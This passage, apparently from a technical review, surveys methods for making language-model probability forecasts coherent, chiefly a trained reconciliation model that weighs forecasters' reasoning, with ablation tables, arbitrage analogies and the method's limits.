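Paleka and colleagues therefore tried only a few checks, using GPT-4o-mini on questions from news articles. The table compares the uncorrected model with four rounds of adjustment, except in the last row, which shows adjustment on four related questions in turn.

| Related questions | Failures on the check used | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Negations | 43% → 9% | 0.185 → 0.201 |
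| Paraphrases | 27% → 3% | 0.185 → 0.175 |
| Events that could count as evidence | 27% → 20% | 0.185 → 0.173 |

Adjusting on negations made the forecasts more coherent on the negation check but less accurate. It also raised the failure rate on the check for "A and B" from 20% to 65%. Adjusting on paraphrases and evidence questions was associated with better scores, but the paper reports no reliable gain in accuracy overall. Negations could have done worse because adjusting on them averages two answers in log odds. If a model handles negated questions badly, that average can be worse than its original answer.

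### Asking related questions together

Asking all the related questions in one prompt can prevent conflicts between forecasts. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 stock-return events at once, the guaranteed profit from betting against its forecasts fell to roughly what rounding alone would produce. Asking about an event and its opposite together also reduced the profit, but pairing events with looser logical links increased it. The experiment measured only coherence, not whether the joint forecasts were more accurate.

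Kotawala studied a harder case, in which different models handle different outcomes. In one example, four models each estimated the probability that the largest US IPO by an AI start-up in 2026 would come from a particular sector. Their answers totalled 250%. On 30 such lists of outcomes, describing the whole list in the prompt cut the average distance from coherence from 0.260 to 0.066. With four outcomes, those distances correspond to totals about 52 and 13 percentage points away from 100%. Giving the models search results instead of the description raised the distance slightly. On a set of 100 lists, asking another model to reconcile the answers cut the average distance from 0.214 to 0.028.

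### Comparing the reasons behind the forecasts

Mechanical repairs cannot tell a well-supported forecast from a careless one. Yuan and colleagues therefore trained a model to use the reasoning behind each forecast as well as the number. Their system works in three steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 writes questions related to the original: its negation, a chain of narrower and wider events and, where possible, the other outcomes of a partition. Another model call checks the relations. The resulting cluster has 7.2 questions on average, including the original.
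2. GPT-5.1 searches the web and forecasts each question separately. It also writes a short explanation, reasons for and against, and the main uncertainties.
3. A smaller open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, receives the whole cluster with its forecasts and reasoning, and answers yes or no to each question. The revised forecast is the probability of the "yes" token, rescaled so that "yes" and "no" total 100%.

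Yuan and colleagues trained the Qwen model to minimise

0.33 · Brier score + 0.33 · inconsistency + 0.34 · squared change from GPT-5.1's forecasts.

Only the original questions count towards the Brier score, because most of the generated ones have no recorded outcome. For negations and partitions, the inconsistency term squares the gap between the sum of their probabilities and 100%. For nested events, it penalises any amount by which the narrower event's probability exceeds the wider one's. The last term discourages changes that improve neither accuracy nor coherence.

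The training questions came from ForecastBench releases between March 2025 and February 2026. The test questions were the same 1,587 on which √3 scaling had not improved GPT-5.1's forecasts. They all appeared after the Qwen model's release, so it could not have learned their outcomes in its original training. The results are averages over three training runs.

| Measure | GPT-5.1 | After reconciliation | Change |
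|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.1517 | 0.1375 | −9.3% |
| Squared gap, event and negation | 0.0468 | 0.0052 | −89% |
| Squared gap, partitions | 0.2237 | 0.0220 | −90% |
| Wrong order, nested events | 0.0186 | 0.0032 | −83% |

Before reconciliation, the probabilities for an event and its negation typically missed a total of 100% by 22 points, and those for a full set of mutually exclusive outcomes missed it by 47. Reconciliation reduced these gaps to about 7 and 15 points, so a set of outcomes can still total 85% or 115%. These figures are square roots of the squared gaps, which fell by 90%, so the gaps themselves fell by about two-thirds.

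Accuracy improved by 11.1% on questions from prediction markets and by 7.7% on those from databases.

### Where the extra accuracy came from

Yuan and colleagues compared the full method with other repairs and with versions of it that lacked one component. The table shows changes from GPT-5.1's original forecasts, so negative figures are improvements. The middle column combines negations and partitions.

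| Method | Brier score | Gaps in totals | Nested events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Without the inconsistency term | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Mean of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| GPT-5.1 in place of the trained Qwen model | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
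| Without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| GPT-5.1 given the forecasts and rules, but no reasoning | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Removing the reasoning made the clearest difference to accuracy, cutting the improvement from 9.3% to 2.7% (p = 0.0002 for the difference). The version without reasoning could still learn from training which kinds of question usually resolve Yes, so such patterns probably explain little of the full method's gain.

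The related questions added no measurable accuracy. A version that compared ten runs of the same question was about as accurate, and so was the version trained without the inconsistency term. The plain mean of ten runs was not significantly less accurate than the full method (p = 0.21). Related questions made the forecasts agree without detectably reducing accuracy. Most of the accuracy came from training a model to weigh several accounts of the evidence.

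Averaging ten independent runs cut the squared gap by 76% for negations but only 21% for partitions. Such averaging removes 90% of the random part of a squared gap and none of the systematic part, which implies that about 85% of the squared gap was random for negations but only about a quarter for partitions. Compression and neglect of unnamed alternatives would both produce this pattern, since they distort totals over long lists but not over two outcomes. Both would also push totals above 100% for lists of mostly unlikely outcomes, but squared gaps do not show whether totals were above or below 100%.

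The negated questions help explain why projection gained so little. GPT-5.1's forecasts for them had a Brier score of 0.176, compared with 0.152 for the originals. Projecting only these pairs would average each forecast with the one that its negation implies. By the formula for blending forecasts, the result would score about

(0.1517 + 0.1765)/2 − 0.0468/4 = 0.1524.

The average score for the two questions would improve from 0.1641 to 0.1524, as Kotawala's proof requires, but the score for the original question would get slightly worse. Putting about three-quarters of the weight on the original forecast would have scored 0.149. Choosing that weight requires knowing the outcomes, but it shows how much the score depends on which forecast deserves more trust.

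GPT-5.1 could not make this judgment from the numbers alone. When it was given every forecast in the cluster and the rules, it returned coherent probabilities that were 4.0% less accurate. When the prompt included the reasoning, it improved accuracy by 5.8% but removed few of the conflicts. The two prompts also differed in other ways, including whether they listed the rules, so the reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

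### Arbitrage and taking a side

Pure arbitrage, like projection, can make prices coherent without making them accurate. Suppose contracts that pay a dollar if a candidate wins cost 50, 30 and 35 cents for three candidates, whose true chances are 50%, 30% and 20%. An arbitrageur can sell one of each for $1.15 and pay out a dollar whoever wins, without knowing which price is wrong. *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (Kroer, Dudík and colleagues, 2016) shows that when an automated market maker sets the prices, the trade with the largest guaranteed profit moves them to a projection onto the set of coherent prices. The market maker's pricing formula determines which projection. If every price fell by 5 cents, the prices would add up to a dollar, but all three would be wrong.

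A trader with evidence about the third candidate can sell that candidate's contract alone. At 35 cents, the sale earns 15 cents on average but loses 65 cents if the candidate wins. Enough such trades would lower the price to 20 cents and leave the two correct prices unchanged. Correcting only the wrong price therefore takes a trader willing to risk money on which price is wrong.

The Qwen model has a similar task but no money at risk. Its training uses the Brier score as a penalty in place of trading losses, but only on past questions with known outcomes, whereas a trader also loses money on mistakes about new questions.

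### Limits on what reconciliation can fix

Every repair requires knowing how the questions are related. Yuan and colleagues handle negations, partitions and nested events, but not conditional probabilities or looser links, such as the effect of a recession on an election. They checked 50 approved groups of each kind by hand and found no mistaken relations, though an error rate of up to 5.8% for each kind would be consistent with that result.

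The clusters are also small, because the Qwen model is too expensive and slow to reconcile many forecasts at once. Mechanical repairs can handle much larger sets. Kroer and colleagues tested theirs on about 5,000 linked contracts from a 2010 US college basketball tournament with 2⁶³ possible outcomes. Once the calculation became fast enough to be practical, their method produced more accurate prices than one that removed only part of the arbitrage.

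Small clusters leave conflicts between the answers different users get. The two people with opposite questions about Taiwan would get separate clusters, so their answers could still add up to more than 100%. The reported reductions in inconsistency apply only within clusters.

Training the original forecaster to be coherent could avoid this problem. *Revealed Rationality* proposes a training penalty for incoherence that can be calculated without knowing outcomes, and Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the guaranteed profit from a Dutch book as a penalty. Either penalty would have to be combined with a measure of accuracy, because coherent forecasts can be uninformative.

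Forecasts can also agree perfectly and all be wrong, like the earlier election prices of 72 cents for the favourite and 7 cents for each of four longshots. If a model gave the same figures as forecasts, projection would not change them. A model trained on outcomes could learn to correct the errors, but they add only 0.0016 to the average Brier score, so the training signal for correcting them would be weak.
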